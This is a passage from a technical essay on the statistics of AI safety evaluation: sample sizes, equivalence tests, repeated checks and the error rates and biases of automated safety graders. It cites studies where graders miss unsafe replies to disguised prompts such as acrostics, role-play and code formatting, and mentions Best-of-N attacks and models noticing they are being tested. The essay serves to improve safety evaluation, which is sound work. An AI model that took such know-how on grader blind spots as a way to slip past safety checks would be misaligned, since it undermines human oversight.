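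Even the figure of 840 prompts applies only if the two models' true scores are equal. If one model's true score is 99% and the other's is 98%, showing that they are within two points of each other takes about 1,800 prompts. For equal models, halving the margin to one point quadruples the requirement to nearly 3,400 prompts.

Running both kinds of test gives four possible outcomes:

| | Significant difference | No significant difference |
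|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent within the margin** | A real difference, but a small one | Close enough to treat as equal |
| **Equivalence not shown** | The models differ, possibly by more than the margin | Too little data to decide |

Only the top row gives a reason to stop ranking models by their scores. The two test results in the top-left cell can both hold when the sample is large. *NOLLI* (2026), a paper about a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested 12 models for equivalence between their scores in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, although four also showed significant differences, of up to 4.8 points.

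The bottom-right outcome, neither equivalence nor a significant difference, is common. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. With a two-point margin, about 71% of the comparisons had this outcome. A developer who retired tests for lack of a significant difference would have counted these as ties.

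Choosing a margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't provide. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight models at the ceiling with a five-point margin, which it justified by the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and the next group. That margin may be good enough for choosing a model to do a task, but not for safety. If a model is 98% safe, a five-point drop raises its failure rate from 2% to 7%. Even the two-point margin in the calculation above allows one model to fail twice as often as the other.

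### Giving both models the same prompts

The discussion so far has assumed that each model gets different prompts. Developers usually give all models the same ones, and comparing the results on each prompt can then give more statistical power without adding prompts. If both models fail on the hardest prompts and pass the easy ones, differences in difficulty cancel out of the comparison.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test compares b, the number of prompts that only the first model passes, with c, the number that only the second passes. It ignores prompts that both models pass or both fail. If the models are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, like the numbers of heads and tails in b + c tosses of a fair coin. In that case, the variance of the gap between their pass rates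 is the share of prompts on which they disagree, divided by n, the total number of prompts.

How much pairing helps depends on how far the models' failures overlap. If the failures overlap only by chance, pairing gains nothing, and comparing the 99% and 98% models still takes about 2,300 prompts. The comparison takes about 1,560 prompts if the weaker model fails on half of the prompts that the stronger one fails on, and about 780 if the weaker model fails on all of them. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed for the equivalence test, from about 840 to 430 for two 98% models that share half their failures.

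Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. But they were comparing a model with cheaper-to-run versions of itself, and models from different companies are likely to share fewer failures.

At the two-sided 5% level, the exact version of McNemar's test can't give a significant result when two models disagree on fewer than six prompts, even if every disagreement favours the same model. If one model fails none of 40 prompts and the other fails two, they disagree on only two, so the developer knows without running the test that the difference won't be significant.

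Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items on which models are unlikely to disagree, since they add work but no information about how the models differ. A developer could likewise drop prompts that every model refuses, but only when comparing models. The remaining prompts would no longer give a model's failure rate on the original test, and a regression check needs the easy prompts because a badly degraded model might fail them.

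Prompt-by-prompt results can also reveal differences between models with the same total score. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons had equal scores, but in 128 of them the two versions got different items right. Two models that each fail 2% of a safety test might fail on entirely different subjects, so a developer should look at the failures before concluding from equal scores that the models behave the same way.

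### When 400 prompts count as 73

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Safety tests often contain several versions of one request, such as the same question about explosives asked directly, in a story and in another language. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that accounts for this was about three times the naive one, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the difference was only 10%, so the developer has to measure the effect on each test.

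A standard approximation for the effective number of prompts, when they come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, is:

effective n = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

If a developer writes 40 requests in 10 versions each, and scores on versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 prompts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. Miller's correction for this grouping isn't enough when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

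Asking a model the same prompt several times has similar limits. Averaging the replies removes some of the variation between them, but it doesn't add new situations. Miller works through a case in which the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two replies per prompt cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. In that case, a score from 40 prompts can't be more precise than one from 120 prompts with a single reply each, however many replies are averaged.

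When a model passes nearly every prompt, the value of repeating prompts depends on whether its failures are random or confined to certain prompts. If it always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, repeats add no information. If it has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. A developer can check by repeating a sample of prompts and seeing whether the same ones fail again.

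### Checking the trigger at every release

Retirement is usually permanent, so each release at which a developer applies the retirement rule is another chance to retire the test by mistake. Suppose the top models always differ by an amount that the test detects with 80% power. Each release then has a 20% chance of a "not significantly different" result. Over ten releases with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Reusing the prompts correlates the results and so lowers this figure, but the risk still grows with repeated checks.

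An equivalence test is safer but has the same weakness. If the true difference is exactly at the margin, each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding equivalence, and ten independent checks have a 40% chance of doing so at least once. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in approving updates to AI systems that analyse data. Its remedy is to divide a fixed error budget unequally among the checks, giving check r a share of 6/(π²r²). The shares never add up to more than one, however many checks there are.

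If the total error rate across all checks is capped at 5%, the first check can use a 3.0% error rate, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. For the equivalence test on two models that each score 98%, these stricter rates raise the requirement from 840 prompts to about 980 at the first release and 2,200 at the tenth. A developer can limit this increase by running the test only when there is some reason to consider retirement.

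Sun and colleagues use new data for every check. They warn that an update can fit a reused benchmark without working on anything else. In their extreme case, a system answers every stored example correctly and all others wrongly. An error budget doesn't protect against this kind of overfitting.

A related problem arises within a single release if the developer keeps adding prompts until the result is significant. This raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) shows the effect on leaderboards. With six tied models, two standard ranking methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when researchers checked the results once, at a planned point, but the methods' guarantee no longer held under continuous monitoring.

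Some newer methods allow the developer to stop labelling at any time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes one that decides whether an update has improved a model, made it worse or changed it by less than a set tolerance. It runs four one-sided tests as people label one prompt after another. Each test starts with an imaginary stake of 1, bets against a hypothesis and rejects it if the stake reaches 40. If the hypothesis is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so the total risk is at most 5% whenever labelling stops.

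This three-way decision suits retirement much better than a plain significance test, because it requires evidence to conclude that a difference is negligible and lets the developer keep collecting labels until there is enough. However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that when the sample size is fixed in advance, methods that allow this flexibility can't have more power than the best ordinary test, and in practice they have less.

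*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) restarts its statistical tests whenever a benchmark gains new items, because the average score on the enlarged benchmark is a different quantity. For the same reason, a developer who adds harder prompts to a safety test should not carry over an earlier finding of equivalence.

### How rarely benchmark papers report uncertainty

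Few published benchmarks give readers the statistics they need to judge whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Practice may have improved since then, but many benchmarks from those years are still in use.

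*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically reported as single figures without confidence intervals. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some way, most did so only in disclaimers.

Yu and colleagues also object to calling these proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour. To estimate risk in use from a failure rate on chosen prompts, the developer must also account for how often people make such requests and how serious the harm would be. All the intervals and sample sizes above are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample from some larger set. If the developer picked 40 prompts by hand, a perfect score supports the 7.2% limit only for prompts of that kind.

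Claims that two models perform equally well have even weaker support. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None came with a numerical equivalence margin set in advance, and none came with item-by-item results from the supporting tests, so readers could not run an equivalence test themselves.

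## How grader errors hide real differences between models

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every label is correct, but graders miss some unsafe replies and flag some safe ones. If a grader makes these mistakes at the same rates for every model, the models' scores move closer together and can bunch even on a long test with hard prompts. If the rates differ between models, the scores can also differ between models that are equally safe.

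### How much a gap shrinks

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that it labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe replies that it labels safe. If p is a model's true unsafe rate, the unsafe labels consist of the unsafe replies that the grader catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

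Collecting the terms in p gives a straight line:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one model's rate from another's:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language-model judges.

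Suppose Model A gives unsafe replies to 4% of prompts and Model B to 1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%:

Model A: 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.96 = 5.7%

Model B: 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.7%

J is 0.67, so the grader measures the three-point gap as two points. Model A is four times as unsafe as Model B but looks only about one and a half times as unsafe.

With correct labels, the developer would need about 420 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With this grader, the same formula gives about 1,730. The smaller gap multiplies the number of prompts needed by 2.2. The false alarms raise both models' measured rates, which adds chance variation and multiplies the number by another 1.8.

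Some graders do much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, while three small general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. The published figures give a J of about 0.82 for the classifier and 0.05 for the weakest grader. A real three-point gap between two tested models would appear as 2.4 points with the classifier and less than 0.2 points with the weakest grader.

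### The false-alarm floor

As models become safer, p approaches zero and the observed unsafe rate approaches the grader's false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity. With the grader in the example, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would still score only about 97% safe. That is the test's ceiling, but a developer who sees several models stuck at 97% might conclude that scores have stalled below the ceiling.

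In each row below, the first model is four times as unsafe as the second. The last two columns give the number of prompts per model needed for 80% power.

| True unsafe rates | Observed rates | Prompts, perfect grader | Prompts, this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 4% | 13.7% and 5.7% | 94 | 209 |
| 4% and 1% | 5.7% and 3.7% | 420 | 1,730 |
| 0.4% and 0.1% | 3.27% and 3.07% | 4,350 | 119,000 |

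Grader errors roughly double the number of prompts needed to tell the two models apart in the first row and multiply it by 27 in the last row. The increase is so large in the last row because about 98% of the unsafe labels the grader gives the safer model are false alarms.

When unsafe replies are this rare, reducing the grader's false alarms helps a comparison more than catching more of the unsafe replies. For the models at 4% and 1%, raising the grader's sensitivity from 70% to 95% cuts the number of prompts needed from 1,730 to about 1,030. Raising its specificity from 97% to 99.5% instead cuts the number to about 790.

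This complicates the advice of Collot and colleagues, who recommend choosing the grader with the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. In one of their examples, Judge A has 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and Judge B has 57% and 92%, so A has the higher balanced accuracy. A is the better choice for separating models with unsafe rates of 20% and 10%, which takes about 770 prompts with A and 850 with B. But for rates of 4% and 1%, B is slightly better, needing about 6,100 prompts compared with 6,500 for A. They drew the true rates in their simulations evenly from 1% to 50%, so most of the simulated models were far less safe than a frontier model on an ordinary refusal test.

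Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Some attack tests request many replies to the same prompt and count a success if the grader labels any of them harmful. If false alarms are independent, a grader with a 3% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag at least one of 50 safe replies 78% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, found that false alarms disproportionately inflated the reported success of one such method, Best-of-N, which tried each request up to 10,000 times.

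A grader with almost no false alarms can still mislead if its sensitivity is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge gives two models a 0% failure rate, both may be safe, or the judge may be missing their failures. Putting a limit on the true rate requires independent human labels.

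### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. In the worked example, the estimator converts 5.7% and 3.7% back to 4% and 1%.

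The correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.67, so it doesn't restore the lost statistical power, and a difference that was not significant before is still not significant.

The corrected rate also depends heavily on the estimated specificity when unsafe replies are rare. If the true specificity is 97% and the developer estimates 98%, Model B's corrected rate is 2.5% instead of 1%. An estimate of 96% gives −0.5%, which is impossible. Measuring the specificity to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, requires about 1,100 hand-labelled safe replies.

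Equivalence tests also need a narrower margin. When J is 0.67, showing that two models' true rates are within two points of each other requires showing that their observed rates are within 1.34 points. If both models are truly 98% safe, this raises the number of prompts needed per model from about 840 to about 3,960. A developer who leaves the margin at two points allows a true gap of about three points.

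### When the error rates differ between models

All of this assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model, an assumption Collot and colleagues list among the limitations of their analysis. When unsafe replies are rare, small differences in error rates between models matter a great deal. In the table, sensitivity is always 70% and only specificity changes.

| Effect on the gap | True unsafe rates | Specificity for each model | Observed rates |
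|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2% and 2% | 97% and 99% | 4.3% and 2.4% |
| Hidden | 4% and 1% | 99% and 97% | 3.8% and 3.7% |
| Reversed | 4% and 1% | 99% and 96% | 3.8% and 4.7% |

Adding prompts makes this worse. A gap created by grader error becomes more statistically significant, and models whose real gap is hidden by grader error eventually pass an equivalence test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that confidence intervals account for chance variation but not systematic mismeasurement, and that a comparison of attack success rates must account for both.

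*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows judges ranking two models in the wrong order on real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers to biology questions from two small models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both results were statistically significant. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

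Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models made the reversal larger, putting Gemma 3 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. PPI++ estimates each model's score from a hand-labelled sample of its own answers and adjusts the result with the judge's marks on the rest. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by at least about 14 points, roughly three times the true gap.

The results on mathematics questions better match the case of a developer whose models have bunched scores. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the judges' scores showed significant gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points. The differences in J between the models were not significant, so a check for unequal error rates would not have revealed a problem. Fiedler measured the correctness of answers, not their safety, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety tests.

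Writing style is one possible reason for unequal error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety graders' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. The graders' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the subject, and averaged slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so that average applies to hard cases, not to a typical test.

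The choice of judge can also change one model's score far more than another's. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical advice, two judges labelled the same 3,534 replies. GPT-5.4-nano labelled as unsafe 1,147 replies that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled as safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 for Grok 4.3. Switching judges would therefore move Gemini's unsafe rate by about 49 points relative to Grok's, although the comparison doesn't show which judge is right.

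Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety under its own judge and near the bottom under judges from other companies. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges also appeared to favour their own family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. Fiedler's Gemma judge underrated a model from its own family. Using a judge from another company can fix favouritism, but it won't help if that judge has the same trouble with the type of fault that one model makes most often.

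### Verdicts that depend on the policy's wording

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges' verdicts change when a safety policy is reworded but keeps the same meaning. They gave judges records of AI agents' actions and a written policy, which they rewrote in three ways. One rewrite rearranged the sentences, another replaced words with synonyms, and a third moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite meant the same as the original.

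The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled 500 records, and the other judges labelled 200 to 245 each. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the background rate of these changes.

| Judge | Changed verdicts, identical prompt | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
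| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The judges did respond to the policy's content. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, rewrites that kept the policy's meaning also had a significant effect. Ambiguous records don't fully explain this effect, although they made up half of the main dataset's sample, compared with about 10% of the full dataset. On clear cases alone, the extra changes were still between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four smaller judges.

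GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge, changed its verdicts no more often with a rewritten policy than with an identical one. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. That rating seems too harsh, since the comparison with an identical policy suggests that most of those changes were probably random.

Even if a grader were otherwise perfect, flipping 3.5% of its verdicts at random would give it a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, higher than in the worked example. Real flips probably cluster on borderline replies, so the minimum false-alarm rate would be lower on a test with few such replies.

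The policy's wording is a bigger problem when a developer compares a new model's score with an old model's. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer who updates the policy's header between releases could therefore make the new model look less safe than its predecessor. Grading both models' replies again with the same policy text avoids this problem. Weng and colleagues did not rank the agents that produced the records, so their results don't show how often a wording change would alter the ranking of models.

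### Agreement depends on the kind of harm

A refusal to help with a violent crime is easier to recognise than unsafe financial advice. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on both kinds of case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used 300 replies about regulated advice and automated decisions and 56 about violence and other overt harms, and translated all of them from English into five other languages.

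They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges rated whether the English replies were safe, their alpha was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for advice. Across all languages, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for overt harms and was never above zero for advice.

Raw agreement on the English advice was 74%, but most judges labelled nearly everything safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Alpha can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge, but the labels also show the disagreement here. Scores on financial advice are therefore likely to depend heavily on the judge, and a developer should settle the policy on such advice before interpreting any gap between models. Scores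 on overt harms depend less on the judge.

The study also tested style directly by having a language model rewrite each advice reply in ten ways, such as more formally, more briefly or with the verdict first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on versions of the same reply matched only 78% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o-mini. Some versions endorsed the advice more strongly or more cautiously, which could reasonably change a verdict. Still, the Gemini judge could give different scores to two models that offer the same advice in different styles. All the original replies came from one model and none had human labels, so the study can't show which judges were right or whether their errors differed between models.

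### Seven graders on a Chinese safety test

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the error rates needed to estimate how much graders would distort a real comparison in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They wrote 538 risky prompts in Chinese and disguised them in 21 ways, such as role-play, codes and acrostics, to make another 8,877. Four models produced 37,660 replies to these prompts. Three strong language models labelled each reply, a fourth reviewed disagreements, and three experts checked samples.

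By these reference labels, Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe replies to 30.1% of the disguised prompts and Qwen3.5 to 11.7%, a gap of 18.4 points. The last column shows that gap multiplied by each grader's J, assuming the grader had the same error rates for both models.

| Grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.51 | 9.4 points |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.39 | 7.2 points |
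| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.39 | 7.1 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.35 | 6.4 points |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.20 | 3.7 points |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.20 | 3.7 points |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.25 | −4.7 points |

Even the best of the seven graders would hide about half of the gap. PolyGuard flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones, so it would rank Kimi as the safer model. Qwen3Guard can label a reply as disputed, which the table counts as safe. Counting those replies as unsafe would raise its J to 0.45 and change the size of the gap it would show.

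On the undisguised prompts, the models' true unsafe rates ranged from 0.9% to 3.4%. A false-alarm rate of 3% would be higher than the true rates of three of the four models.

The results also show how a grader's errors can affect models unequally even when the grader doesn't favour any of them. Acrostics, which spell out a message with the first letters or characters of successive lines, produced the most unsafe replies, but no grader caught more than 26% of the unsafe replies to either kind of acrostic prompt. Some disguises also worked better on some models than on others. Kimi was especially vulnerable to one role-play prompt, for example, and DeepSeek-V3.2 to requests for answers formatted as code. A model whose unsafe replies come mainly from disguises that the grader tends to miss will look safer than an equally unsafe model whose unsafe replies are easier to catch.

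These graders may have higher sensitivity on other tests. The reference policy counts a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe, including the translation of a sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. A grader trained on a different policy could label that reply safe without misreading it. Language models also produced most of the reference labels, and one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came from the same company as one of the four models under test.

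### Estimating grader bias and model scores together

Developers often check a grader first and compare the models afterwards, as two separate analyses. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, combine them. Their framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, uses a Bayesian generalised linear model, a kind of regression that gives a range of plausible values for every effect. It treats each score as the result of several effects on a hidden continuous scale:

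hidden score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

In one of their examples, which uses simulated data, a researcher and two automated graders mark answers from two language models, A and B, from 1 to 10. Grader A belongs to the same family as Model A, and Grader B to the same family as Model B. The regression also estimates the cutpoints, which are the points on the hidden scale where one mark changes to the next.

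The analysis finds that Model A gives better answers and that both automated graders mark more strictly than the researcher. Given these two effects, Grader A marks Model A higher than expected, and Grader B marks it lower than expected. This suggests that the graders favour models from their own families, but the plausible ranges partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

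The breakdown is useful because a grader effect that applies equally to both models doesn't change their order, but one that differs between models (a grader-by-model effect) can. Estimating these effects together also includes the uncertainty about the graders in the comparison of the models.

The same method works for safe/unsafe labels if the hidden score is the log-odds of an unsafe label, but the grader-by-model effect can then be misread. In the worked example, the grader has the same error rates for both models. Yet its errors multiply the odds of an unsafe label by about 1.4 for the model at 4% and by 3.8 for the model at 1%, because false alarms matter more when unsafe replies are rare. This difference would appear in the regression as a grader-by-model effect. Such an effect shows that the grader distorts the gap between the models, but it doesn't prove that the grader favours one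 of them. To check for favouritism, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, using human labels on that model's own replies.

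## Testing a grader directly, and replacing it as models improve

A developer can check a grader without looking at the tested models' scores by giving it an anchor set, a collection of replies already known to be safe or unsafe, and seeing whether it labels them correctly. If it does, the models' similar scores probably have another cause, such as easy prompts. Adding more prompts won't help if the grader mislabels the anchor set.

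### Planting known faults

One way to get a reply that is certainly bad is to add an error to a good one. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri did this with records of AI agents looking up test results and ordering drugs in a simulated hospital database. Ghafouri started with 193 records that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 copies with one error each. The eight types of error included a wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a missing laboratory check. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't reacting to the editing itself.

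Six open-weight models then judged every record separately. Ghafouri measured how well each one told the faulty copies from their originals:

paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty copy flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs

The score is the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their originals, so it directly measures J, the multiplier by which a grader shrinks the gap between two models. A grader that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

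When the judges could see the full record, the two best, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, each scored 0.81. The weakest, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.67. Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

A score of 0.81 would preserve about four-fifths of a real gap between models, but it is a poor measure of how likely a single warning is to be right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are faulty. The strongest judge would catch about 85 of the 100 faulty records and wrongly flag about 260 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 25% of its warnings would be right. If 5% of the records were faulty, 63% of its warnings would be right. On the planted set, where faulty records outnumber correct ones by more than two to one, nearly 99% of the judge's warnings were right. A developer should therefore never quote the share of correct warnings from an anchor set as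 if it applied to ordinary use.

The smaller gpt-oss 20B scored only 0.69, but it flagged just 1% of the correct records, so about 42% of its warnings would be right if 1% of records were faulty.

The average score also hid weaknesses on particular kinds of fault. Averaged over the judges, discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for values the agent misreported. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults overall but none of the 38 missing laboratory checks. An anchor set therefore needs enough examples of each kind of fault for the developer to report results for each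 kind separately.

A developer could build the same kind of test for refusals. The original might be a reply that discusses burglary in general terms, and the faulty copy would add one usable sentence about slipping a latch. A control copy would reword the original without adding information. With 200 such pairs, the developer could measure a discrimination of about 0.81 to within roughly six points.

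Planted faults are probably easier to catch than many natural ones. Ghafouri's records came from short tasks in one simulated hospital, and each faulty copy had a single error. A grader that fails a planted-fault test needs repair or replacement, but one that passes may still miss subtler harm in real replies.

### Choosing the anchors

Where faults can't be planted, people have to label the anchors. Agreement between several language-model judges can't replace those labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns that judges that check one another can come to agree while drifting away from human judgement, for example by scoring fluent answers above accurate ones.

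How a developer picks replies for labelling also matters. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared how well four judge models recognised signs that a model knew it was being tested, using 65 transcripts that the researchers had rated by hand. But those transcripts came from the 72, out of 352, that at least one judge had already flagged, so the comparison couldn't reveal any case that every judge had missed. A developer can avoid this problem by adding a random sample of replies that no grader flagged. Difficult cases also help, such as those in JudgeStressTest, a public dataset released with *A Coin Flip for Safety* to expose judge failures.

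The developer has to hold back some of the anchors while adjusting the grader's instructions. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 answers for faithfulness to their source and repeatedly rewrote a judge's prompt to match those labels, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They then tried the prompt on 108 answers they had held back. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels fell from 0.555 to 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kimi, a second judge that used the finished prompt, stayed at 0.71. Without the held-back answers, the researchers would have greatly overestimated how well DeepSeek matched the human labels.

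When the safety policy changes, the grader needs to be tested again with labels that follow the new policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with how they already assessed safety. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, saw many verdicts change when they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The developer can't assume either result for a particular grader.

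### Checking what the grader can see

A grader that fails on its anchors may lack information rather than ability. When Ghafouri's judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. No judge could have detected errors that left the answer unchanged from the answer alone, and the judges' discrimination on those errors was −0.01. A developer who looked only at the detection rate would have thought the judges caught about half of them. Showing the judges the agent's actions helped a great deal, and adding the database's responses raised discrimination by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported values.

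Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar effect in ordinary factual writing. In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but one passage gave it as $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it flagged the answer when it could also read the passages.

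On a larger set of labelled claims, giving three judges access to the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795 (J rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55). The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge did much better with the source than any judge did without it.

Giving a grader more material does not always help. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article undid most of the benefit of showing it the article. They studied factual errors, so the size of the effect may differ for safety. Still, before replacing a safety grader, a developer should check whether it receives the system prompt, the results of any tools the model used and the full policy. Supplying a missing document may be cheaper and more effective than switching to a stronger model.

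### Whether graders age

A trained grader learns from the replies of the models that existed when its developer built it. Newer models may make different mistakes, or the same mistakes in more convincing prose.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this effect by training judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. Their main dataset was a set of olympiad-style math problems with known solutions. They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three models as judges, using three training methods, on about 70,000 answer pairs from one group or the other. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score about 25%.

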